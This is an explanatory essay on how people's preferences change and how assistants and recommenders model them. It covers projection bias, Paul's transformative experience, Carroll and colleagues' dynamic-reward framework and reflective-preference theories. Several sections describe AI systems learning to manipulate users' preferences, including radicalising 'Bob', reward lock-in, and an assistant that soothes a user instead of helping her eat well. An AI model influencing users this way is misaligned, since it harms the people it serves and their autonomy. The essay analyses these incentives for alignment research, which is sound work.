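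People who report more change in their past than they expect in their future may sometimes be right. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 said that they had become more open and more extraverted over the past ten years but did not expect to change further. Their answers broadly match an earlier meta-analysis, in which openness rises until adolescence and then stays level for most of adult life.

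The concert prices have a different weakness. As Jarrett notes, people know things about a former favourite that they can't know about a current one. They may have disliked its later albums or already seen it several times. On the other hand, people usually pay less for a pleasure they must wait ten years for, yet here they offered more. The study shows that people value a current favourite highly, but it doesn't show how much of the $49 difference comes from misjudging their future taste.

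### Direction and size of change

Whether people accurately predict how much they will change depends on how error is defined, as a dispute over life satisfaction shows. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used three waves of a long-running American survey to compare the changes people predicted with those they later reported, and found that most people were accurate or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, analysed the same data and concluded that people systematically expect too little. Busseri and Harris (2020) replied that one side had measured the direction of change and the other only its size.

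The same person can be too optimistic about a change in their satisfaction and also underestimate its size. Suppose someone expects their satisfaction to rise by 0.5 points, and it falls by 1.5. They were too optimistic by 2 points, and they expected a change of 0.5 points but got one of 1.5. *Realism and Illusion in Americans' Temporal Views of Their Life Satisfaction*, by Lachman, Röcke and colleagues, reports errors of direction among 3,793 adults surveyed twice, eight to ten years apart. Average satisfaction changed little, but young adults expected theirs to rise and older adults expected theirs to fall.

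Life satisfaction is not a preference, and people may forecast it differently from their tastes. The dispute still matters for an assistant, because when Ana says that she will still like stew next year, she may be giving her best guess rather than a confident prediction. The assistant can treat "no change" as the most likely outcome while allowing for a substantial chance that her tastes will change. It would learn more by asking her how likely they are to change than by asking whether they will.

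### People's forecasts of their own ratings

The HorizonBench survey data are well suited to testing this because Li and colleagues asked participants to forecast their own ratings. In the first survey, participants forecast their ratings for all 52 preferences two, four, six, eight, ten and twelve weeks ahead. At each later survey, they made new forecasts for the remaining dates. They also forecast the ratings connected with events they had planned. When a rating differed from an earlier forecast by at least two points, they could explain why.

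Li and colleagues note that projection bias predicts flatter lines for people's forecasts than for their later ratings. That pattern alone would not be enough to show the bias, because the later ratings also contain noise and the effects of unforeseeable events, which even a perfectly sensible forecast leaves out. A stricter test would take the cases in which someone forecast a change and compare the actual change in their rating with the forecast one. If people foresee only 70% of each coming change, as with $\alpha = 0.3$, actual changes should average about 1.4 times the forecast ones. Careless forecasts would push this ratio below 1, so a ratio clearly above 1 would be good evidence of projection bias.

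Researchers can also use the data to compare each person's forecast with a no-change forecast and with a trend forecast from the same person's earlier ratings. If people's own forecasts are no more accurate than the no-change forecast over a few weeks, an assistant gains little by asking for them. The events would be the more interesting test, because participants knew what they had planned, and a model working only from past ratings would lack that information.

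### Can language models follow people through time?

A digital twin might avoid projection bias, since it doesn't get hungry or cold. It would still need to predict how a change in circumstances affects a particular person. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested whether twins take the date into account. They used survey data from several waves of the COVID-19 pandemic and varied what they told the language models about when the survey took place. Some prompts gave the date or described the state of the pandemic and recent events, while others gave a wrong date or made-up events.

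In the main test, on the tenth wave, this information made little difference. For three of the four models, raw accuracy varied by at most half a percentage point across versions of the prompt. Gemma-4-31B-it, the best of them, stayed between 78.4% and 78.8%. The fourth, gpt-oss-120b, did worse with made-up events and past dates, scoring between 73.6% and 74.9%, which suggests that it was using them. Tests across all the waves gave similar results. The models usually recognised the date and events in the prompt, so they hadn't simply overlooked them.

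Constant accuracy does not prove that the twins did not account for the date, because even an ideal twin would gain little from knowing it if most people's answers hardly changed during the pandemic. A sharper test would use only the questions on which people's answers changed, and check whether the twins' answers changed with them. The test the researchers ran was easier than real forecasting in one respect, because the pandemic was already over and the models could have learned about it in training. An assistant that has to predict Ana's tastes for next spring has no record of that spring to learn from.

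In *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, Vaid and Whillans (2026) studied day-to-day change using PsyDyBench, a benchmark of 300 invented employees whose personality traits follow published averages. One language model described each employee and wrote an account of six working days. Other models read these accounts and rated the employee's engagement, creativity, trust in the team and how safe they felt speaking up at the end of each day. The researchers compared the ratings of 34 models with relationships that earlier studies had found in real people.

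The models mostly got the direction of effects right. When personality should make someone more or less engaged on average, for example, the ratings agreed with the published direction in 84.3% of cases. For the effects of daily events, they agreed in 72.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. But the correlations between a day's events and that day's ratings were only about 0.05, while published studies of people report 0.20 to 0.70. Using larger models or changing the prompt did not help.

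As with projection bias, the predicted direction of change is more accurate than the predicted size, though the cause is probably different. All the models read accounts from the same writer. If that writer barely mentioned the day's events, or made them seem unimportant, every model would have had little to react to. Vaid and Whillans describe the daily signal in the accounts as faint. The benchmark also covers moods at work over six days and has no real individuals to compare against, so it is only indirect evidence about lasting changes in taste.

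The difference between Ana's scores has to fall by 1.4 before light food becomes the better choice, and it actually falls by 1.8. A twin that correctly predicts a move towards light food will still order the stew if it predicts less than 78% of the change.

### Transformative experience

So far, the difficulty has been one of accuracy. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), argues that for some choices people can't make the necessary forecast at all. Her best-known example is the decision to have a first child. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

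1. To choose rationally in the usual sense, a person has to judge how good each possible outcome would be and how likely it is.
2. In major personal choices, how good an outcome would be depends largely on what living through it would be like for that person.
3. Some experiences are unlike anything a person has had before, and only the experience itself can teach them what it is like. Someone who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room could know all the science of colour and still not know what seeing red is like.
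4. Having a first child is an experience of this kind, so a childless person can't judge its value to them in advance.
5. It may also change what the person cares about most, so their present preferences are a poor guide to how they will judge their life as a parent.
6. People therefore can't make this choice rationally in the way they usually try to, by imagining each future and picking the one that they would prefer.

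Paul's claim is stronger than the projection-bias formula, in which a person gives some weight to their true future utility but too much to their present utility. If premise 4 is right, they have no access to their true future utility. Paul suggests that people can choose on a different basis, by asking whether they want to discover what life as a parent is like and who they would become. She does not conclude that having a child is always irrational.

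Premise 2 is questionable because people also have children for reasons that don't depend on what parenthood feels like, such as a promise to a partner. Premise 4 may be too strong, since a childless person who knows what it is like to lose sleep and to love someone has at least some idea of parenthood. The most important reply for a preference model is that Ana doesn't need to imagine parenthood herself. She could rely on people who have already become parents, and an assistant with enough data could summarise their experience for her.

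Medical evidence shows that asking people who have lived with a condition can help predict what life with it is like. One study that Loewenstein and colleagues cite asked people to rate life on dialysis on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. People who were not patients predicted 0.39, while dialysis patients reported 0.56. Someone who relied on imagination alone would expect a much worse life than patients describe. The gap grew when other researchers made such scales more precise, which suggests that it did not arise just because the two groups understood the scale differently.

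That study compared different people, but another followed patients who were waiting for a kidney transplant and asked them to predict their quality of life a year later, with and without the operation. Those who received a transplant had overestimated the quality of life they later reported, and those who did not had underestimated it. Reports from earlier patients could have corrected both errors, on average.

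Paul replies that an average does not tell one person how their own life will go. Of 100 people who resembled Ana before they had children, seventy might report that life became better by 2 points and thirty that it became worse by 3. The average would be a gain of 0.5 points, which none of them experienced, and Ana could not tell from it whether she would be among the seventy or the thirty.

Ana can still rationally use the average, just as a patient who doesn't know whether an operation will succeed can use its success rate. If she knows nothing else that bears on her case, her expected gain is 0.5. The rejoinder has more force when outcomes vary widely and nothing about the person beforehand predicts them. If 98 of the 100 parents had reported a gain, the difference between the average and Ana's own case would hardly matter.

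More detailed data can narrow the gap, but perhaps not by much. Peng and colleagues' statistical model of survey answers explained less than about 8% of the differences between people, even with hundreds of other participants' answers available. The figure for parenthood could be higher or lower. The records are also biased, because most of the people in them chose to have children and may have been more likely to enjoy it than those who chose not to.

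Two parts of Paul's case would remain even if the data were perfect. One is that Ana may want to decide whether to have a child from her own point of view. If she feels strongly drawn to having one but gives up the idea because of a table of results, she has replaced her own judgment with other people's experience in one of the most personal choices of her life. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much she values making the decision herself, however accurate the data are.

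The other comes from premise 5. Parents judge parenthood using preferences they may have acquired by becoming parents, and people without children judge their lives using their own preferences. Both groups could sincerely report that their own life is the better one. An assistant could then correctly forecast that Ana will be glad of her decision whether or not she has a child, but that forecast wouldn't help it decide which to recommend.

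## When acting on the model changes the user

A forecast about Ana can come true because the assistant acted on it, as when it ordered hearty dinners every night and kept her taste from drifting towards light food. Researchers can't detect this from her choices alone, but they can estimate the average effect of such an assistant on many users. They could randomly give half of a group the assistant and let the other half order for themselves. At month 6, everyone would choose from the same menu with no recommendations. If the first group picked hearty food 80% of the time and the second 40%, the assistant would have caused the difference, even though its predictions for its own users looked accurate throughout.

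### Exposure, persuasion and learning

An assistant that only offers Ana hearty dishes may keep her from finding out that she would love a noodle salad. Her taste may not have changed, but she can't ask for a dish she has never heard of, so the log will contain no evidence against the model. Showing her the salad would correct this. Repeated exposure can also change people's tastes, because familiarity can make something more appealing.

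Persuasion changes what Ana believes or feels about dishes she already knows. Carroll and colleagues continue their story of Alice, who asked her assistant to keep her off unhealthy food. This time the assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly but content, an outcome that would have horrified the earlier Alice.

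Ana might also doubt that she would like a lentil dish, try it because the assistant suggested it, and be glad she did. Cooking teachers change people's tastes in this way, and many people pay them to do it.

All three can leave the same record of dinners, so a system that has data only on Ana's choices can't distinguish them. Researchers could show her the missing options, correct any false claims, and ask whether she welcomes the change and how it came about. Her approval would not rule out manipulation, because successful manipulation can produce approval too.

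*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. If so, a few dinners would influence Ana's preferences more at month 6, when her scores differ by only 0.4, than at month 0, when they differ by 1.4.

### A decision process with changing rewards

Engineers usually describe a system that acts repeatedly as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, in which the reward function can change. It has five elements:

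- The *states*, $S$, are situations in the world outside the user's mind, such as which restaurants are open.
- The *cognitive states*, $\Theta$, cover whatever affects how the user evaluates things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. A single cognitive state is written $\theta$.
- The *actions*, $A$, are what the system can do, such as ordering a dish.
- The *transition function*, $T$, gives the probability of each next situation and next cognitive state, given the current ones and the action. Influence enters here, because tonight's stew can affect what Ana wants tomorrow.
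- The *reward functions*, $R_\theta$, give one set of evaluations for each cognitive state. $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ is how highly someone in state $\theta$ rates an action $a$ that takes the world from situation $s$ to situation $s'$.

Cognitive states include beliefs because methods that learn rewards from people's feedback can't reliably separate a change of preference from a change of belief or mood. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count a change of belief alone as a change in the reward function, but doubt that anyone can fully separate the two in practice.

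Ana can rate a dinner that she will eat when her tastes are different, so the same dinner has several ratings, one from each cognitive state she could be in. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and in an ordinary decision process the best policy has the highest expected total reward. Here, different reward functions may favour different policies. Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every reward function the user could come to have. In that case, designers have to decide which cognitive states' ratings count before they can say which policy is best.

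The definition of influence also needs a baseline. A policy influences the user if it makes their cognitive state develop differently than it would have if the system had always done nothing. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every optimal policy under that objective influences the user, even by accident. "Doing nothing" is hard to define for a video service, which has to show something.

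### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the main example, a system can show a user named Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his natural state.

| Bob's rating of each action | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| In his natural state | −100 | +10 |
| In his influenced state | +100 | −100 |

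Natural Bob never wants to see this content, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he stopped being one.

Suppose the system maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment, which Carroll and colleagues call *real-time reward*. It adds up

$$R_{\theta_0}(s_0,a_0,s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1,a_1,s_2) + R_{\theta_2}(s_2,a_2,s_3) + \dots$$

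where each step uses Bob's cognitive state at that step. If the system shows the content at the first step, natural Bob rates it −100. At the second step influenced Bob rates more of it +100, which brings the total to 0, while doing nothing twice would have earned 20. At the third step the total reaches 100, compared with 30 for doing nothing. From then on, influence gains another 90 points at every step, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will choose it.

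| Total over ten steps, by whose ratings | Always show the content | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's | −1,000 | 100 |
| Influenced Bob's | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Bob's at each moment | 800 | 100 |

A system can change Bob without containing any explicit plan to do so. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over a long period is rewarded for whatever users click at the time, so it can exploit patterns in how users change to get more clicks. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for systems with two reward functions, where influence is irreversible and its effects are certain. If the user's long-run average reward is higher after the influence than it could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always influence the user, because the continuing gain eventually outweighs any one-time loss of reward at the start.

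The arithmetic justifies influencing Bob to make him more satisfied only if +100 means the same amount of satisfaction for influenced Bob as for natural Bob, and if satisfaction at different times can be added together. If natural Bob could foresee the ten-step result, he could block it by exaggerating his dislike to below −800, but influenced Bob could exaggerate in return.

Another of their examples is harder to defend. In a normal state, a person rates inaction at 5 and an influencing action at 0. In the influenced state, they rate inaction at 25 and the influencing action at 20. The person prefers inaction by 5 points in both states, but a system that maximises real-time reward will still choose the influencing action at every step except the last, because it keeps the person in the state that gives higher ratings. Over ten steps, this sequence earns 185, compared with 50 for inaction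 throughout.

A shorter planning horizon would protect Bob but could harm other users. A misleading headline wins a click immediately and loses the reader's trust later, so a system that considers only the next click will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. But planning further ahead also lets a system build a compulsive habit in the user. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. A recommender that picks each video by its predicted effect on total viewing time can learn to act on a long horizon, even though it appears to consider only one choice. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly retraining such a system on the results moves it towards the best long-term strategy, provided its predictions are accurate enough.

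### Reward lock-in

Engineers could instead learn Bob's reward function once, at the start, and use it to judge everything that happens later. This *initial reward* objective seems safer because giving Bob new standards doesn't change how the system is scored. If Bob starts in his natural state, the system doesn't influence him.

If the user starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps showing him the content. Suppose he then loses interest by chance and returns to his natural state, where he rates the content −100. The system still counts it as +100, so it influences him back into being a conspiracy theorist. This is reward lock-in, an incentive to keep or make the user's preferences match the ones the system learned first. It goes beyond the error of an outdated model, which only fails to track the user's change of mind, because it gives the system an incentive to prevent or reverse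 that change.

Carroll and colleagues describe how this could happen in a cooking video game where a robot helps a human player. The player initially enjoys only delivering finished dishes, but comes to like each task more every time they do it. Delivering one onion would shift half of the player's preference from dishes to onions. Judged by the player's initial preference, time later spent on onions is worth less, so the robot has an incentive to stop the player from ever putting an onion in the pot.

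Ana's assistant could have the same incentive. Her month-0 scores value every hearty dinner 1.4 more than a light one, whatever she thinks of it at month 6. If she can refuse dinners, the assistant does better by those scores when she keeps liking hearty food, because she refuses fewer hearty dinners. Asking her again every few months may not help, because by then she may sincerely say that she prefers hearty food, and the retrained model would match the old one.

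An assistant that judges by a user's initial preferences can also push the user away from them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. An assistant that follows this initial ambition motivates him to become one. He then hates the life, rating it −10 at every step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because he originally wanted it.

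### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight "notions of alignment", which are objectives that a designer might adopt. The third column shows what the system would do under each objective if Bob started in his natural state and the system ran for many steps.

| Notion | Whose evaluation it uses | Effect on Bob | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Influences him | Permits unwanted influence whenever it leads to higher ratings later |
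| Final reward | The user's at the end, applied to everything before it | Influences him, even with only one step | Permits almost any influence that the user ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Leaves him alone | Permits lock-in, and influence like that on Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | The one the user would have had at each moment without the system | Leaves him alone | Still permits influence like that on Derek, and ignores improvements the system could bring |
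| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, but only among policies that leave the development of their preferences unchanged | Leaves him alone | Often forbids nearly all action |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Permits influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer has chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Permits unwanted influence if the choice is wrong, and sometimes even if it is right |
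| ParetoUD | Every one the user could come to have, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Often forbids nearly all action |

The UD in ParetoUD stands for "unambiguously desirable". ParetoUD picks a policy that passes this test. Any other passing policy that is better by some evaluations is worse by others. ParetoUD can recommend action when the possible selves agree. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both think either is better than staying stuck, so the system may encourage either one.

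Several of these notions resemble current practice. Recommenders trained on clicks roughly maximise real-time reward. The usual way of training language models on human comparisons is closer to maximising final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when flattery or confident language may already have affected them. These matches are approximate and rest on simplifying assumptions, for example that the system can tell what cognitive state a user is in.

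### Does helping require a best policy?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that every notion either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their invented examples are enough to show that a rule can fail, but not how often it would fail in a real product.

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD fail in a very different way, by preventing beneficial behaviour. The researchers judged that neither led to clearly undesirable behaviour in any of five examples. But ParetoUD rules out anything that any self the user could become would object to. If a system can affect many parts of someone's life, at least one of those selves will probably object to almost anything useful it could do.

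Their most general argument uses an example that is mathematically identical to Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired she rates the nudge −100, but once she is energised she rates it +100. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but not want a recommender to convert Bob. Any rule that uses only the ratings and probabilities gives the same answer in both cases, so it will get at least one of them wrong.

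Designers therefore need more information than the five elements contain, such as whether Diana signed up for a trainer that would push her. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent whether or how people want their own preferences to change. A richer model could separate the two cases, but designers would have to learn those wishes from people too, and those wishes may also change. Even Diana's case is debatable, and the researchers consider it roughly acceptable to leave her alone.

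They respond to their own conclusion by suggesting that helping someone acceptably may not require a single best policy. People help friends whose wishes change, without a theory of which wishes should count. Societies also make collective decisions, even though mathematicians have proved that no way of combining people's preferences has every desirable property. Designers could similarly rule out clearly bad forms of influence and accept trade-offs among the rest.

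This reply is persuasive for an assistant that makes modest suggestions and stops when its user objects. It is less convincing for a system trained to maximise a score, because such a system will find any harmful influence its designers forgot to rule out. Unlike a friend, it can try thousands of approaches on millions of people and keep whichever works best. Someone must also decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, which partly revives the philosophical dispute over whether an earlier or a later self has more authority.

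### Simulating the effects of a recommender

Researchers can estimate how a recommender would change its users before deploying it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Each user's preference was a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users were more likely to choose items close to their own direction, and their preferences gradually moved towards ones they expected the recommender to satisfy more easily.

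The researchers generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each and used three quarters of them to train a neural network. The network's only inputs were the recommender's past offers and the users' past choices. From these it estimated each user's next preference, which a fixed formula turned into a predicted choice. Training adjusted the estimates until the predicted choices matched the real ones. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers had it make an offer, sampled a choice from the network, added both to the history and repeated the process.

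To identify suspicious changes, they then asked how much users would have valued the items they chose if they still had their initial preferences, or if they had the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. A recommender that scores well only by the preferences it has induced deserves investigation. The *penalised* recommenders were trained to maximise the sum of engagement and these two scores, while the others were trained to maximise only engagement.

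| Recommender | Engagement, by users' preferences at the time | Same items, by starting preferences | Same items, by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by drawing users towards one region of the circle. The items users chose there were worth almost nothing by their starting preferences. The short-term recommender moved users the same way, but less strongly.

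With the penalty, the long-term recommender kept users much closer to both comparison sets. It scored well on those measures partly because it was trained on them. The drop in engagement, from 7.49 to 5.28 (about 30%), is more informative. Carroll and colleagues describe the drop as slight, but a company that depends on engagement might not.

A real company could not see its users' true preferences, so the researchers also trained and evaluated recommenders using only the neural network's estimates. The penalty still worked, and the penalised recommender still scored higher than the unpenalised one. But the estimates understated how harmful the unpenalised recommender was. The items it chose had an estimated value of +1.48 and a true value of −1.83, measured by the preferences users would have had under random recommendations. A company that checked only whether the estimate was positive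 would have missed the problem.

The simulation also had favourable conditions. Carroll and colleagues deliberately made users more predictable in some parts of the circle, so that a recommender would benefit from moving them there. They assumed they knew how preferences produce choices, although the estimates held up fairly well when that assumption was somewhat wrong. Random recommendations are also a questionable stand-in for life without a recommender, since few people choose their films or news at random. The penalty applies to any departure from the comparison preferences, including a new interest that the user welcomes.

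Language models can make simulated users more lifelike. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 such users saw recommendations only for action and horror films and then rated 500 random films. They tended to rate the overrepresented genres higher, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations. The researchers take this as a sign that the simulation reproduces the known effect of repeated exposure, and they call for further validation. A language model may have learned about that effect from its training text, so its behaviour can't independently confirm that real viewers would change in the same way.

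### Evidence from real users

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a working platform, which ran a temporary campaign as part of a content moderation effort meant to promote social good. The campaign changed users' behaviour, and the recommender learned from that behaviour and changed the mix of content in their feeds. Users remained more engaged after the campaign ended. The researchers argue that this lasting engagement came from the recommender's adaptation and not just from the campaign's persuasiveness or novelty, based on the changes in users' feeds and other evidence.

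The experiment is good evidence that a recommender can learn from behaviour that an intervention has caused and then prolong the effect. It is weaker evidence that users' preferences changed, because it measured engagement. The campaign may have revealed interests that people already had, allowing the recommender to serve them better. The researchers suggest using such campaigns to discover hidden preferences. To tell whether preferences were revealed or changed, they would need to measure them outside the personalised feed, before and after the campaign.

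There is therefore little field evidence that deployed recommenders change people's lasting preferences. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice, and the 2026 experiment does not measure it either. Kanwal and Tran open their paper by claiming that YouTube's recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan in a weekend, but they cite no study for it.

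Such studies are hard to run. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that platform policies limit experiments on real users and that these experiments observe users only for short periods, while simulations can cover long periods but depend on their assumptions. A two-week experiment could show that a recommender changes what people click, but it would probably miss a change like Ana's, which took six months.

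## Reflective preferences and how they are measured

A model can predict Ana's choices perfectly, without having influenced them, and still lead to dinners she would not endorse, because her reflective scores differ from the ones behind her choices. Nobody can observe reflective scores directly, and philosophers disagree about what they should represent.

The disagreement is easier to see with videos than with dinners. Suppose Ana watches short videos in bed until one in the morning on most nights. She is tired the next day and wishes she did not want to watch them.

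### Four definitions

Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), separates ordinary desires from desires about desires. One of his examples is an addict who craves a drug but does not want to act on the craving. Similarly, Ana wants to watch another video but also wants to stop wanting it. If this *second-order preference* is the one that counts, an assistant should help her stop watching.

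An assistant can learn this preference by asking her, but her wish may be as badly informed as the desire it is about. For example, she may want to stop only because her sister makes fun of her. Frankfurt was explaining free will and what makes someone a person, so he didn't need to show that second-order desires are a good guide to people's interests.

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) explains what is good for someone in terms of a *fully informed preference*, which is what a person would want their actual self to want if they had full and vivid knowledge of their situation and reasoned without mistakes. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk is hard to digest, so a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. A fully informed Ana might know that she loses fifty minutes of sleep to the videos, but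 also that they are the only part of the day when she stops worrying about her mother. She might want the actual Ana to watch for twenty minutes, which matches neither Ana's habit nor her wish.

*Retrospective endorsement* is what a person approves of when they look back. It doesn't require imagining a hypothetical self, but the answer can depend on when the person is asked. Ana may regret the videos the next morning and be glad of them a year later because one of them got her into baking. If her values have changed by then, it is also unclear why her later judgment should override her earlier one.

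In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He meant this for humanity as a whole, and only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, but the idea also applies to one person. Extrapolating Ana's wishes means imagining changes to her character as well as her knowledge. If she wishes she were someone who read novels at night, her *extrapolated volition* might be to read. But she might equally reasonably conclude that she had been too hard on herself about the videos. Yudkowsky called this unpredictability "spread" and treated it as a reason for caution.

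| Definition | Possible result for Ana | How an assistant could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order preference | No videos | Ask what she wishes she wanted |
| Fully informed preference | Twenty minutes of videos | Tell her how the videos affect her sleep and mood, then ask |
| Retrospective endorsement | None, or some, depending on the date | Ask the next morning and again much later |
| Extrapolated volition | Novels, or videos without the guilt | Only by predicting how she would develop |

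### Objections to full information

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubts that anyone could have the knowledge that Railton's account requires. To compare different lives, the informed self must know what each is like from the inside, which a description may not convey. Living the lives one after another would not work either, because each would affect how the next one felt. For example, someone who has lived in many other ways can't discover what it is like to live an Amish life and know nothing else. Erasing their memory between lives would solve that problem, but they would need all the memories back to compare the lives, and they might then not judge any of them fairly.

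Sobel also raises the possibility that the informed self would see an ordinary person's life as many people see life after severe brain damage, and would prefer that the ordinary person were dead.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati adds that what people make of information depends on their character. A shy person and an outgoing one learn different things from the same party, and no one could have all the traits needed to appreciate every life. And if full information changed Ana enough, the fully informed Ana would be a stranger to her, and she might have no reason to follow that stranger's advice.

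Railton's account has a partial answer to the worry about death. The informed self chooses for the actual person, in that person's circumstances. If the informed Ana imagines she is about to become the ordinary Ana again, she has a reason to want that life to go well. This doesn't explain why the ordinary Ana should listen to a stranger, but she could accept the changes one at a time. She would probably want to know how much sleep she is losing, and would trust her own opinion more once she knew, though her reason to trust her changed opinion gets weaker as the changes add up.

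The objections are also much stronger for choices about a whole life than for choices about an evening. Ana has spent evenings with videos and without them, so she already knows what both are like and lacks only a few facts. Under a modest version of the theory, she would get the information that bears on this choice and remain recognisably herself. But someone has to decide which information is relevant. A designer who told Ana about her sleep but not about her worries would probably get the answer "no videos".

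### Two systems sharing one user

Kleinberg and colleagues build a mathematical model from their comparison of online platforms to a host refilling a bowl of chips. In the model, a feed offers a user one item after another, and an impulsive "system 1" reacts to each item first. With probability $p$ the item appeals to system 1, and the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise, a deliberate "system 2" decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking into account that it will sometimes lose control.

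Three other numbers matter. While system 2 is interested, an item is worth $\bar{v}$ to it on average. After each item, it remains interested with probability $q$. The time spent on one item would be worth $W$ if the user did something else. The expected length of a session is then

$$\frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term is the number of items up to the point where system 2 has had enough. The second is the number that system 1 adds. Each item in the first group is worth $\bar{v} - W$ to the user, and each one in the second costs $W$, so the user's expected welfare is

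$$\frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If this is negative, the user stays away, and both session length and welfare are zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's "moreishness". The table shows what happens to Ana if $W$ is 1 and $\bar{v}$ is 1.5.

| Feed | $p$ | $q$ | Videos per session | Ana's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
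| Slightly more moreish | 0.83 | 0.90 | 15 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |

Two of these feeds keep Ana for 14 videos, but one is worth seven times as much to her as the other. A company that records only the length of her sessions can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the original feed more moreish, her sessions get steadily longer until she suddenly quits. Her engagement is highest just before she quits, when the app is worth nothing to her.

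In this model, better prediction can also make Ana worse off. Suppose a well-meaning company believes that she watches longer when she is happier. It can show her the original feed or the moreish one, and it uses a learned model to predict which one she will watch longer.

| How often the model is right | Average videos per session | Ana's average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 3 |
| 75% | 13 | 2 |
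| 100% | 14 | 1 |

The company harms Ana because it has the wrong goal, and a more accurate model helps it reach that goal more often. If the choice were between the original feed and the one that stays interesting for longer, the same improvement in accuracy from 50% to 100% would raise her welfare from 6 to 7.

Moreish content may also be more enjoyable on reflection, so removing all of it would not always help. If $\bar{v}$ were $1.5 + 0.4p$, Ana's welfare would rise from 5 at $p = 0$ to 6 at $p = 0.5$, then fall to zero at about $p = 0.90$, where her sessions would be longest. A company would need evidence from outside the session to know which side of the peak it was on. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a small amount of such data could help.

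The model treats system 2's preferences as the user's real ones and gives no weight to the pleasure that system 1 gets. This is an assumption on which the four definitions differ. Someone who thinks Ana's late-night enjoyment is good for her would calculate her welfare differently.

### What it costs to steer a feed

Ana could try to retrain the feed by refusing the videos she wishes she did not want. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how far ahead a user must look for this to be worthwhile. In the paper's model, system 2 decides whether to open an item, and system 1 determines how long the user stays with it. The platform maximises time spent and uses people's refusals to infer what kind of user they are.

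Suppose the feed can offer Ana a clip worth 0.8 to her or a documentary worth 1. The clips hold everyone's attention for twice as long, and many other users like them best, so the feed offers clips by default. When Ana refuses one, she gives up 0.8 now in return for an extra 0.2 at each later step. Her *effective horizon* is roughly the number of steps she takes into account. Refusing is worthwhile only if

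$$\text{effective horizon} > \frac{\text{value of documentary}}{\text{value of documentary} - \text{value of clip}} = \frac{1}{1-0.8} = 5$$

If the clip were worth 0.95, she would have to look more than 20 steps ahead. Steering is therefore hardest when each clip is only slightly worse than the alternative, even though those small losses add up over hundreds of evenings. A user who doesn't look that far ahead keeps watching clips, so the feed keeps showing them to her.

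A button for expressing dislike would make this easier, because Ana could send the signal without giving up every clip. If the effort of pressing it were equivalent to a loss of 0.05, the required horizon would fall from 5 steps to 3.25, and less effort would shorten it further.

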